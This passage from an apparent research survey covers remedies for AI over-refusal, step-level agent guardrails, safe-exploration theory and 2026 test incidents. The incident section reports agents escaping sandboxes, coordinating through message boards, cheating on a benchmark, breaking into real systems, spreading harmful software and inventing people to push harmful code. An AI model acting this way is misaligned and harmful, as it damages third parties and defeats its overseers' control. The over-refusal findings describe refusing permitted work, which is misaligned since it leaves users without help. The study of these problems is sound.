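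Kim and Kim also examined which part of each prompt most influenced the model's response. For a model trained on complete refusals, a risky word had the most influence in 48 of 79 XSTest prompts, and a meaningful part of the request did in only seven. For the reasons-only model, a meaningful part had the most influence in 78 of the 79.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with helpful answers, to the training set, but a developer has to decide which prompts to add. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for prompts near the boundary between answering and refusing. They had a language model write harmful prompts in seven languages and rewrite them as harmless ones. To choose among the rewrites, they identified harmless prompts that several models refused and calculated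 the average shift from a model's internal representations of harmful prompts to its representations of these. They kept the rewrites whose representations had shifted from the harmful original in the most similar direction.

The method was good at finding difficult cases. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 refused 6% of the unselected English prompts and 61% of the selected ones. But training on prompts chosen this way reduced over-refusal only slightly more than training on randomly chosen look-alikes.

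Lu and colleagues instead changed how the model represents look-alikes, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Their method, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before refusal training. This stage uses 250 look-alikes and 500 harmful prompts to make the model's internal representations more similar within each group and less similar between groups. Learning to refuse harmful prompts should then have less effect on how the model responds to look-alikes. However, the extra stage lowered LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on a science quiz from 45% to 39%.

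Chen and colleagues got mixed results when they tried contrastive refinement on Google's Gemma 7B. Compared with ordinary training on similar data, it reduced over-refusal on four of five tests, but increased it on XSTest and lowered a safety score from 96% to 89%. Their own method finds the ten main directions in the harmful gradients and removes them from the updates for look-alikes, then adds a contrastive term. It performed better in their tests, but it doesn't change the updates for harmful examples, so its success does not directly confirm their explanation of over-refusal.

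Kim and Kim's remedy is to leave out the stock refusal and train the model only on the reason for refusing. Reasons that named the request, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal," worked better than generic ones. The model answered 80% of XSTest prompts after training on specific reasons and 66% after generic ones. Adding "Thank you for asking!" before every reason lowered the figure to 44%, so even a friendly stock phrase can cause over-refusal. But a model trained only on reasons may lecture users about a danger without telling them that it is declining to help.

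López-Ávila and colleagues trained the model on its own responses, a technique called self-distillation. They instructed it to refuse harmful prompts, used a classifier to confirm that it had, and then trained it to refuse without the instruction. A single attempt produced no usable refusal for 20% of the prompts. Discarding those prompts could have removed the hardest cases, so they tried again with stronger instructions and reduced the share to 0.2%. For harmless prompts, they trained the model to stay close to its original behavior. In one comparison, XSTest refusals fell from 15.2% to 5.2% when the model was trained on its own verified answers to harmless prompts instead of another model's answers.

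They also wrote matched pairs on political topics, each with one request for manipulation and one legitimate request. Adding about 5,000 of the legitimate requests to the training data greatly reduced over-refusal on new pairs, but the model also missed more of the harmful requests.

The table shows the main result for each remedy, compared with similar training without it. The tests differ, so the rows don't show which remedy is best.

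| Remedy | Source | Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes near the boundary instead of random ones | Pan and colleagues | LLaMA2 | 75.1% → 73.8% | Not part of this test |
| Contrastive refinement | Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 29% | 5% → 6% |
| Removing shared refusal directions, plus a contrastive term | Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 34% → 23% | 4% → 4% |
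| Reasons without the refusal statement | Kim and Kim | Llama-3.1-8B | 61% → 29% | 2% → 6% |
| Harmless halves of matched pairs | López-Ávila and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 32.9% → 4.2% | 8.1% → 12.3% |

Most of the remedies reduced over-refusal substantially, and three came with a small increase in missed harms. The test in the last row had 1,539 pairs, so the model made 443 fewer over-refusals and missed 64 more harmful requests. On that test, the change is worthwhile if a missed harm is less than about seven times as bad as an over-refusal. In ordinary use, where harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones, the change could be worthwhile even if a missed harm is much worse than that.

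### Labeling the step where an agent goes wrong

An agent can do something unacceptable while carrying out an acceptable request. A label for the whole run doesn't show when a guardrail should have intervened. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a guardrail with labels for individual steps.

For each unsafe run, a language model marked the step where the risk first became visible, the step that crossed the boundary, and the last step where the guardrail could prevent the harm. At every step, the guardrail can let the agent continue, ask for clarification, or stop the agent. The table applies the researchers' scoring to the office agent's attempt to send the contract to the wrong Sam.

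| Step | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the request | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2. Picks the supplier's Sam | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 3. Opens the contract | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 4. Writes the email | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 5. Tries to send it | −1 | −1 | +1 |

At step 2, the best response is to ask which Sam the employee meant. At step 5, the guardrail earns a reward only for stopping the agent. It loses a point for interrupting step 1, when nothing has gone wrong.

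Existing recordings contained few examples of some violations, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 to write 512 more unsafe runs. They based 328 on the guardrail's mistakes and 184 on gaps in the data. Each unsafe run has a matching benign run that is identical until the boundary and then differs in one detail, such as a permission or a recipient.

In an office version, the agent would attach a salary file to an email in both runs, then send it to the payroll firm in one and a contractor in the other. The earlier steps are identical, so the guardrail has to classify the runs by recipient.

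Adding the 512 pairs improved every overall measure. The guardrail let fewer violations through and interrupted fewer safe runs. Because the researchers added the unsafe runs and their twins at the same time, this result doesn't show how much the twins contributed.

The unsafe runs also helped check new rules. During training, the guardrail wrote rules to explain why its repeated false alarms were harmless. The system kept a rule only if it cleared at least half of the false alarms tested and none of the matching violations.

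The finished 4-billion-parameter guardrail failed to intervene in time in 27.6% of unsafe runs and interrupted 20.0% of safe ones. The figures for StepGuard, the best earlier open guardrail in the comparison, were 32.7% and 21.5%.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Refusal training sorts requests into those the model should answer and those it should refuse. This works poorly for dual-use requests, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Someone who asks how much current sets off a firework igniter may be planning a public display or building a bomb. If the model can only answer fully or refuse, its response has to rest on a guess about the person's purpose.

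In 2025 OpenAI introduced a different approach with GPT-5. Its paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that judges the model's output. One score, s, measures how safe a response is, and another, h, measures how helpful it is. Both range from 0 to 1, and the reward is h × s. These scores for the igniter question are invented:

| Response | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward |
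|---|---|---|---|
| Exact current and wiring instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General safety advice and a referral to the manufacturer's manual | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model it trained to refuse, and ran controlled experiments. It found that safe completions improved safety, especially on dual-use prompts, and made the model more helpful and its remaining failures less severe. The controlled experiments are better evidence, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. A related method, Boundary Guidance, trains a model to avoid answers that are hard for a guardrail to classify.

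Safe completions can still fail if a user combines several harmless-looking answers into something dangerous. The method also relies heavily on the safety score. If the grader misses a dangerous detail that makes an answer more useful, training will encourage the model to include it.

A partial answer can also be an over-refusal. A user who asks how to end a Python process needs the command, not general advice about computers. Kim and Kim therefore counted partial refusals and overly cautious answers to harmless prompts as failures. An agent also can't do some actions partially. The office agent can't partly delete a file, though it can sometimes share a department's total pay instead of its salary file.

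### Measuring both errors at once

Youden's J combines a model's results on unacceptable and acceptable cases, so neither refusing everything nor answering everything earns a high score:

J = share of unacceptable cases refused − share of acceptable cases refused

A perfect model scores 1, and a model whose refusals are unrelated to the request scores 0. The table gives Gu and colleagues' results for four agent guardrails, with J as a decimal.

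| Guardrail | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 96.1% | 65.3% | 0.31 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 48.0% | 19.1% | 0.29 |
| StepGuard | 67.7% | 21.5% | 0.46 |
| StepSafe (4 billion parameters) | 73.0% | 20.0% | 0.53 |

ShieldAgent and Llama Guard 3 have similar values of J, but ShieldAgent interrupts most safe runs, while Llama Guard 3 misses about half of the unsafe ones. J weights the two error rates equally, but developers rarely consider them equally important, so they should publish both rates along with J.

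Matched pairs provide more detail because they show whether a model separates the two cases correctly, refuses both, accepts both, or gets them the wrong way around. Gu and colleagues matched 327 unsafe runs with safe runs of the same task. Before training, the underlying model flagged both runs as unsafe in 55% of the pairs and separated 36% correctly. The finished guardrail separated 76% correctly.

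*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) extends matched pairs to bundles of three prompts for biology research. Its 141 prompts form 47 bundles, each setting the same protein-design task for a benign, a borderline and a dual-use target. In one bundle, the targets are a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and a bacterial toxin. The researchers ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models in May 2026. Strict refusal rates, which leave out partial answers, ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

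Refusing almost all prompts or almost none is not a sign of good judgment. The three risk levels have equal numbers of prompts, so a model that refuses 94.6% of all prompts must refuse at least 83.8% of the benign ones, and its J for benign and dual-use prompts can't exceed 0.16. A model that refuses 0.1% of prompts has a J close to zero or below. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and the model was no better at detecting dual-use requests.

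A low refusal rate can also mean that a model rarely refuses even the requests it should. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 further prompts that every model should refuse, and three models refused only one of 75 attempts. On these prompts, every refusal recorded for an Anthropic model came from a filter outside the model.

Strict refusal rates also miss answers that leave out important details. Nine of the 18 leading models in the study often gave hedged, partial answers to dual-use prompts. Someone would have to read these answers to tell whether they left out the dangerous parts or only added warnings.

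Some developers now report how their models handle both high-risk and harmless prompts. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model refused 64.6% of high-risk biology prompts, the second-highest rate among 13 models. It responded as expected to 97.2% of harmless ones, slightly below the other models' range of 97.7% to 100%.

### Who decides the two sides of a pair

All of these scores depend on the labels being right. Correct labels matter more for matched pairs than for ordinary examples, because the paired prompts are close to the boundary, where people are most likely to disagree. If two reviewers agree on 90% of individual prompts and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on both prompts in only 81% of pairs.

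Official lists can make labels consistent, but they don't settle what a model should do. Weidener and colleagues used lists of dangerous organisms and toxins to assign their risk levels. But the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin could become a treatment for poisoning. A model gets a higher J for refusing to help design one, but a scientist working on an antidote would call that an over-refusal. A high J on this benchmark therefore shows that a model's refusals follow the lists, but doesn't show that they prevent harm.

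Language models can label far more cases than people can, but they may repeat the same mistake throughout a dataset. For StepSafe's 512 added pairs, GPT-5.6 wrote the scenarios, produced both runs and reviewed the results. The guardrail therefore learned one model's view of the boundary, and a review by the same model may miss errors in that view.

López-Ávila and colleagues describe the line between manipulation and legitimate political information as a choice for each deployment, not an objective fact. A civics tutor and a public-sector assistant could use the same model but need different lines. A standard classifier doesn't settle where to draw the line. For example, Llama Guard 3's elections category covers false information about how elections work, but not targeted persuasion.

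A developer could set limits that apply everywhere and let each organization set stricter ones. But the organization's managers may not represent everyone the agent affects. Suppose ten employees judge whether the agent may show draft slides to another team, and six say no. Training on the majority's label would teach the agent to refuse every time, although four employees would have allowed it.

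Developers should therefore record who labeled each pair, why, and how many reviewers disagreed. They can train the agent on the pairs reviewers agree on and teach it to ask about the rest. With the unfinished poster, the agent could have asked the owner before posting the link.

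## Exploring near the boundary without crossing it

An agent that asks about every doubtful action wastes people's time. It could ask less often if it knew more precisely where the harm boundary was. It could learn this by trying actions near the boundary, but some of those would be unacceptable. Safe exploration is the study of how a system can learn an unknown limit without crossing it.

### Finding a line between 0 and 1

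Suppose the office agent writes progress reports for a partner company. The amount of confidential detail in a report ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (everything), and a report reveals too much if that amount exceeds a limit somewhere in between. The developer wants to find the limit to within 0.01, but learns after each report only whether it was acceptable.

The fastest method is bisection. The agent tries 0.5, the midpoint of the scale, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the line, and so on. Seven trials narrow the line's location to 1/128 of the scale. But if the line is equally likely to be anywhere, about half of the trials will be violations, and the first could be serious because 0.5 may be far beyond the line.

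The agent could instead start on the safe side and try 0.01, then 0.02, and so on, stopping at the first violation. This takes up to 100 trials, but the agent crosses the boundary at most once, and by no more than 0.01.

A developer who tolerates two violations needs at most 14 trials. The agent tries 0.14, then 0.27, then 0.39, making each jump 0.01 shorter than the last. After the first violation, it returns to the last acceptable report and raises it by 0.01 at a time. A developer who tolerates three violations needs at most nine trials.

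Without any violations, a yes-or-no signal can't locate the line. If every report so far was acceptable and the most detailed one was at 0.4, the line could be at 0.41 or at 1, and further reports below 0.4 won't help. To find it, the agent has to cross the line or ask someone else, for example by showing a draft to a lawyer. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022) takes the second approach. Between runs, a person labels actions as safe or unsafe, and the algorithm looks for cases whose safety the labels so far don't settle.

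A graded signal can replace the outside answer. Suppose someone can measure how much margin each report left before it would have revealed too much, and the developer knows that the margin never shrinks by more than 2 per unit of detail. After a report with a margin of 0.6, the agent can then add up to 0.3 more detail without crossing the line. In general:

safe step = margin / maximum slope

If the boundary is at 0.6 and the true slope is 1, the agent starts at 0, measures a margin of 0.6 and moves to 0.3. It then measures 0.3 and moves to 0.45. Each step halves the remaining distance, as bisection would, but without any violations. The seventh report, at 0.591, is within 0.01 of the boundary. The limit on the slope doesn't prove that the boundary is near, because the margin could level off before reaching zero. But the readings fall on a straight line that reaches zero at 0.6, so the developer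 can estimate the boundary without crossing it.

The method depends on the slope limit. With a very cautious limit of 10, the agent would need 40 reports. With a limit of 0.8, which is below the true slope, it would jump from 0 to 0.75 and cross the line on its second report.

### Expanding a safe set

Real measurements are noisy, and most choices vary in more than one dimension. Algorithms for safe exploration therefore keep a safe set, a collection of options that are very probably safe. It begins with a few options that people already know to be safe, because otherwise even the first action would be a gamble. The algorithm tests options in the set, uses the readings to add neighboring ones, and repeats. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, add an option x if some option z in the set satisfies:

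l(z) − L × d(x, z) ≥ 0

Here l(z) is a cautious estimate of the margin at z, L is the maximum slope (the Lipschitz constant), and d is the distance between the two options. This is the safe-step rule with an allowance for noise.

The cautious estimate usually comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every option a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ. The standard deviation is small near options the agent has tested and grows with distance from them. The cautious estimate is μ − βσ, where a larger β means more caution. A β of about 1.96 corresponds to 97.5% confidence, according to *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* (Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer, 2018). The paper's analysis implies that this β is right for someone who considers a missed harm 39 times as bad as an over-refusal.

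An option can be safe in itself but leave the agent with no safe way back. For example, a Mars rover might find level ground at the bottom of a crater but be unable to climb out safely. Turchetta and colleagues therefore allow an option only if the agent can safely reach it and return.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) tests a method of this kind, Colsafe-MDP, on terrain data from Mars. The agent starts in an area known to be safe. It repeatedly travels to the place where it is least certain of the safety margin, among those from which it might extend the safe area. Once its uncertainty is low enough throughout the safe area, it stops exploring and collects as much reward as it can without leaving. To save computation, the method estimates safety from a weighted average of nearby readings instead of a Gaussian process.

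| Method | Safety violations | Places certified as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Colsafe-MDP | 0 | 1,979 |
| Earlier method with a Gaussian process | 1 | 674 |

The new method certified almost three times as many places, but a difference of one violation is too small to show that it is safer.

Caution about uncertain options matters more than the choice of statistical model. In *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), an algorithm learned to control a simulated pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. When it planned for the worst case consistent with its data, it incurred no safety costs while learning. A version that relied on its best estimate did incur them, but ended up performing better at the task.

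The mathematical guarantees are often weaker in practice. SafeOpt, a popular algorithm of this type, needs a limit on how irregular the safety function can be, which people rarely know. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, which voids the guarantee. They propose a version that needs only the function's maximum slope. That is also hard to know, and *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), a survey of 18 algorithms, lists estimating it as an open question. Turchetta and colleagues did not use the maximum slope in their own experiments and set β to 3.

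An algorithm that never leaves the safe set may also miss some acceptable options. Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transductive Active Learning* that as an agent collects more data inside the set, its uncertainty about an option outside falls toward a fixed level, usually above zero. If that level is too high, the agent can never certify the option as safe.

Some methods accept a small rate of violations instead. The algorithm in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) keeps violations below a chosen rate and returns to the standard treatment when it can't find a better option that is safe enough. The chance of error in each estimate it makes counts toward that rate. If the rate is 5% and each of four estimates can fail 1% of the time, only 1% remains, and the algorithm may return to the standard treatment too often.

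### Assumptions that language models lack

Murali and colleagues' guarantee requires a safe starting set, a known maximum slope, numerical safety readings and known effects for every action. A language agent can usually meet only the first requirement. For example, the office agent's safe starting set could be drafting emails for people to check and send.

The slope limit is the hardest to replace. An email sending a contract to Sam in the legal department is almost identical to one sending it to Sam at a supplier. Suppose the two are 0.01 apart in a model's internal representation, and the first has a margin of 0.5 and the second −0.5. The maximum slope is then at least 100, so an agent starting from the correct email can safely move at most 0.005. With steps that short, testing one email would reveal almost nothing about any other.

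Developers also rarely get a measurement of how close an action came to the boundary. After a real action, they usually get either a complaint or silence. A guardrail's probability score does vary by degree, but it is another model's prediction and may be badly wrong about unfamiliar cases. The agent also can't know all the effects of sending an email, because the recipient may forward it.

A similar problem arose when As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks that learned from camera images. A network with random starting weights can't yet predict which actions are safe, so the researchers let it practice for 200,000 steps without enforcing the constraint. After that, it had far fewer violations than the methods they compared it with. Those steps made up less than 5% of the data, but on a live system they could have caused harm.

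*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) brings the theory closer to how companies train language models. Each update uses at most half of a cautious estimate of the safety margin. With probability at least 1 − Tδ, every policy the algorithm runs during T updates stays within the constraints. For example, if δ is one in 100,000, the algorithm has at least a 99% chance of completing 1,000 updates without a violation. The proof relies on assumptions about how the constraints behave near their limits, which would be hard to check for a large language model.

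### The price of one-sided feedback

Without graded readings, a learner has to accept some mistakes. The theory of apple tasting shows how many mistakes a learner has to accept when it sees the true label only for the cases it allows.

A learner that refuses whenever it predicts harm can stay wrong forever. Suppose the office agent wrongly classifies every request from a contractor as unacceptable. It refuses them all, so it gets no labels that could correct the error. To discover the error, it must sometimes allow a request that it would otherwise refuse.

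Suppose that, with probability p, a model complies with a request it would otherwise refuse, to test whether refusing is right. Over T requests, this causes at most about pT missed harms. Each mistaken belief that a request is harmful leads to about 1/p over-refusals before a trial exposes it, so M mistaken beliefs lead to about M/p. The sum pT + M/p is smallest when p = √(M/T), where it equals 2√(TM).

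Helmbold and colleagues proved a bound of this form, which Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate as:

expected mistakes ≤ M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

M₊ and M₋ are the maximum numbers of missed harms and over-refusals the underlying method would make if it saw every label. If these are 10 and 4, the method makes at most 14 mistakes with full feedback. With one-sided feedback and 100,000 requests, the limit rises to 1,275. The best testing rate p is then about 0.6%, and up to 632 of the mistakes could be harms the agent caused by testing its refusals.

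Over-refusals raise the bound much more than missed harms do, because the agent finds out when it has allowed a harm but not when it has refused an acceptable request. If exactly one kind of request is unacceptable, the agent can allow everything until the first harm and then refuse that kind, making one mistake in total. If exactly one kind is acceptable and the agent doesn't know which, it may see a long run of unacceptable requests without learning whether the next one is the exception. With full feedback, one mistake would be enough to identify the exception in both cases.

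Raman and colleagues introduced a number called the effective width, W, to capture this difference. Imagine an opponent who tries to present only cases that could still go either way, whatever the earlier labels turned out to be, and who stops once w cases have proved acceptable. W is the smallest w for which there is a limit to how long the opponent can keep this up. When only one kind of request is acceptable, W is 2, because the opponent can keep the learner guessing indefinitely before the first acceptable case, but that case settles the rule. If one of the candidate rules is always right, the best achievable number of mistakes grows in proportion to √((W − 1)T), with a minimum of about one. This leaves three possibilities:

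- If W is 1, the number of mistakes stays below a fixed limit, as when only one kind of request is unacceptable.
- If W is finite but above 1, mistakes grow with √T, as when only one kind is acceptable.
- If W is infinite, mistakes grow in proportion to T, and the learner never improves enough to matter.

When people disagree about labels, no rule is always right. In the worst case, a learner judging T cases then makes at least √(LT/8) more mistakes than the best rule, where L is the number of mistakes an ideal learner might make with full feedback and perfect labels. If L is 4 and T is 100,000, that is about 224 extra mistakes.

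These results assume that an opponent chooses the order of the cases. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, the learner sees all n cases in advance and chooses which to judge next. This gives four possible growth rates: constant, at most log n, about √n, and n.

For a threshold like the one in the progress reports, a learner can make far fewer mistakes if it chooses the order. An opponent can keep picking levels of detail that the learner can't yet classify, so that its mistakes grow in proportion to the number of reports. A learner that chooses the order can allow reports from least to most detailed until one causes harm, then refuse the rest, making at most one mistake.

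For harder sets of rules, the paper gives an algorithm called Prune-and-Eat. It first discards any rule under which very few of the remaining cases are acceptable, because refusing all of them would then cost little. Next it allows the case that the most surviving rules consider acceptable. If that turns out to be a mistake, all the rules that approved the case were wrong, and the algorithm discards them too. When no rules are left, it refuses everything that remains. The total number of mistakes is at most:

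2√(VC × n × log n) + 1

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible the set of rules is. With a VC dimension of 4 and 10,000 cases, the limit is about 1,215 mistakes, and each mistaken trial eliminates at least 6% of the surviving rules.

The office agent can't control the order in which employees send requests, but its developer can grant new permissions starting with the ones that seem safest.

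All of these bounds count a missed harm and an over-refusal as one mistake each. That may be reasonable for a spam filter, but Raman and colleagues also mention predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend. In that case, testing a refusal means releasing someone the model predicts will commit another crime.

### Asking for help

Some harms are too serious to count as one mistake among many. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. In each round, the agent has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and its goal is to maximize the product of these probabilities. If the probability is 0.999 in every round, the agent has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To have a 99% chance, it would need to keep the risk in each round to about one in 100,000.

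The agent never sees these probabilities, but it can ask a mentor to demonstrate what they would do in the current situation. The researchers assume that taking the mentor's action in a similar situation adds risk at most in proportion to the distance between the two situations.

Even so, they prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor falls to zero, catastrophe becomes almost certain in the worst case, even when the mentor would always have avoided it.

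The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and a wrong action carries a risk of at most one in 20,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns about at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest, it has to guess and is wrong about half the time. Over a million rounds, these small risks reduce its chance of avoiding catastrophe to about one in 77,000.

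If the mentor follows a policy from a known set that is simple enough to learn, the agent can make both its total added risk and the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor a question approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It asks the mentor at random moments and lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently from the mentor. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor demonstrated the action the agent plans to take. The random questions limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit how dangerous each departure can be.

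But they may approach it very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the limit for a million rounds is 100,000 questions when n is 1 and about 720,000 when n is 10. Language models describe text with thousands of numbers, so for them the guarantee allows a question in almost every round. A real agent might need far fewer questions, since this is a worst-case limit.

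The guarantee also compares the agent only with its mentor. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, most people approved a clearly dangerous command. An agent with such people as mentors could match them and still be unsafe.

### When mistakes can't be undone

Most theories of learning assume that an agent can make up for any mistake later. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show why this assumption matters with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell." An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it can't tell in advance which is which. If it tries one to find out, it may be stuck with low reward.

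The researchers describe three ways around the problem. Theorists can assume that every error is recoverable, for instance because someone resets the agent from time to time, give the agent from the start enough knowledge to avoid disaster, or let it ask for help. Some earlier work hides the problem by judging an agent only on how well it acts in the situation it has reached, so an agent in Hell counts as doing as well as possible.

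The 2024 result covered only avoiding catastrophe, which an agent might do without doing anything useful. The 2025 paper adds reward, allows actions to change later situations permanently, and never resets the agent. Under similar assumptions about the mentor, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, while the share of rounds in which it asks a question still falls to zero. An early disaster would reduce the reward in every later round, so the agent's average can't approach the mentor's unless such disasters become rare.

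The result shows that safe learning of this kind is possible, but not that it is practical. The bound on the average shortfall shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). With ten numbers describing each situation (n = 10), halving the bound would take about 4 million times as many rounds.

### Choosing how to explore

A developer who suspects that an agent refuses too much can investigate in several ways.

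| Option | Main weakness | When it is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate the action | The simulator may leave out the harm | As a first step when a mistake would be severe or permanent |
| Approach gradually | Needs graded readings and a slope limit | When harm grows gradually and small violations are reversible |
| Allow a few cases that the agent would refuse | Causes some real harm | When mistakes are minor, visible and reversible |
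| Have people review some refusals | Reviewers don't see what would have happened | When refusals are common and a late answer is still useful |
| Ask before acting | Takes time, and people may approve out of habit | When a mistake would be severe or permanent and such cases are rare |

An agent can violate a limit in simulation without hurting anyone, and the violations can also serve as training data, as CF-KKT's imagined ones do. But the simulation has to be isolated from the real world, which it wasn't in several 2026 tests.

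Reviewing the office agent's refusals takes little time. The agent refuses 1,000 requests a month, 920 of them wrongly. A reviewer who read 50 refusals at random would need 100 minutes and would find about 46 over-refusals, as many as users dispute in a month. The reviewer could also use the random sample to estimate the total number of over-refusals.

Whether to allow a trial or ask depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the agent refuses 50 requests of one kind each month, and the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that all of them are acceptable and a 20% chance that none are. If any harm would be obvious, a single trial would settle the question. If wrongly allowing a request is 19 times as bad as an over-refusal, the trial's expected harm is equivalent to 3.8 over-refusals (0.2 × 19). It would prevent an expected 40 over-refusals a month (0.8 × 50), so it is clearly worthwhile.

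If a leak is 1,000 times as bad, the expected harm rises to the equivalent of 200 over-refusals, which would take five months to make up. The developer should ask someone who knows the files instead. If a leak could do irreparable damage, even a favorable average is a poor guide, because the developer may not get the chance to make up the loss. The agent should then keep asking about each new case, even if that remains slow.

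Developers can also make some mistakes easier to reverse. The office agent could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, move deleted files to a recovery folder, and share files through links the owner can revoke rather than as attachments. A developer can then reasonably let it try more actions, although revoking a link doesn't help once someone has read the file.

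## Harm caused by testing and training close to the boundary

Testing an agent in a simulation protects people only if its actions there cannot affect them. In 2026, several AI developers and evaluators discovered that agents under test had acted on real websites and company systems. Training near the boundary is also risky because it can teach a model to give borderline answers or to misbehave in unrelated tasks.

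### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran the models with reduced safeguards on isolated virtual computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the isolation failed because the virtual computers could reach an internal service for installing software, which could reach the internet. Agents used this service to get online and to leave messages for one another, then broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. An independent investigation by the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found that the incident involved roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

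The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Most agents had already found the answer by cheating but believed that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. An agent first got unauthorized internet access on May 26, and an internal team noticed some of this activity at the time. But the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't know its significance. Their staff rebuilt the software service and resumed testing, and agents were back online by July 8. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

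The company has since quarantined the model mainly responsible, restricted internet access and expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning. According to OpenAI's technical report, the guardrails on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model had gained access to a real organization's systems in six of them. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident that the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

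In all four incidents, a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network built by an outside firm, Irregular. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems the model was allowed to attack. In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of that company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

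Anthropic's July report mainly blamed the testing setup, saying the models believed they were in a simulation, but the company had changed its view by September. When researchers replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. It is uncertain how far these rates apply to real systems, because the new test really was a simulation.

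The company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has since added tests that have no permitted solution and give conflicting signs of whether the situation is real. It also now sets requirements for partners that run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards.

Irregular's tests also led to incidents involving other companies. OpenAI reports that one of its models exploited a real website during Irregular's testing after a similar misconfiguration. Willison (2026), a programmer who collects such cases on a blog, quotes similar reports about Meta and Google. Four developers relied on Irregular, so its mistakes could affect all of them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* outlines the measures the firm has taken and its plan for a white paper on running such tests securely.

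### Tests on the live web

In one incident, the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, so no barrier failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of AISI's 43 runs. In the most serious case, according to Willison's account of AISI's report, the agent invented people to try to persuade a software project's maintainers to accept harmful code, but the attempt failed. AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in these tests.

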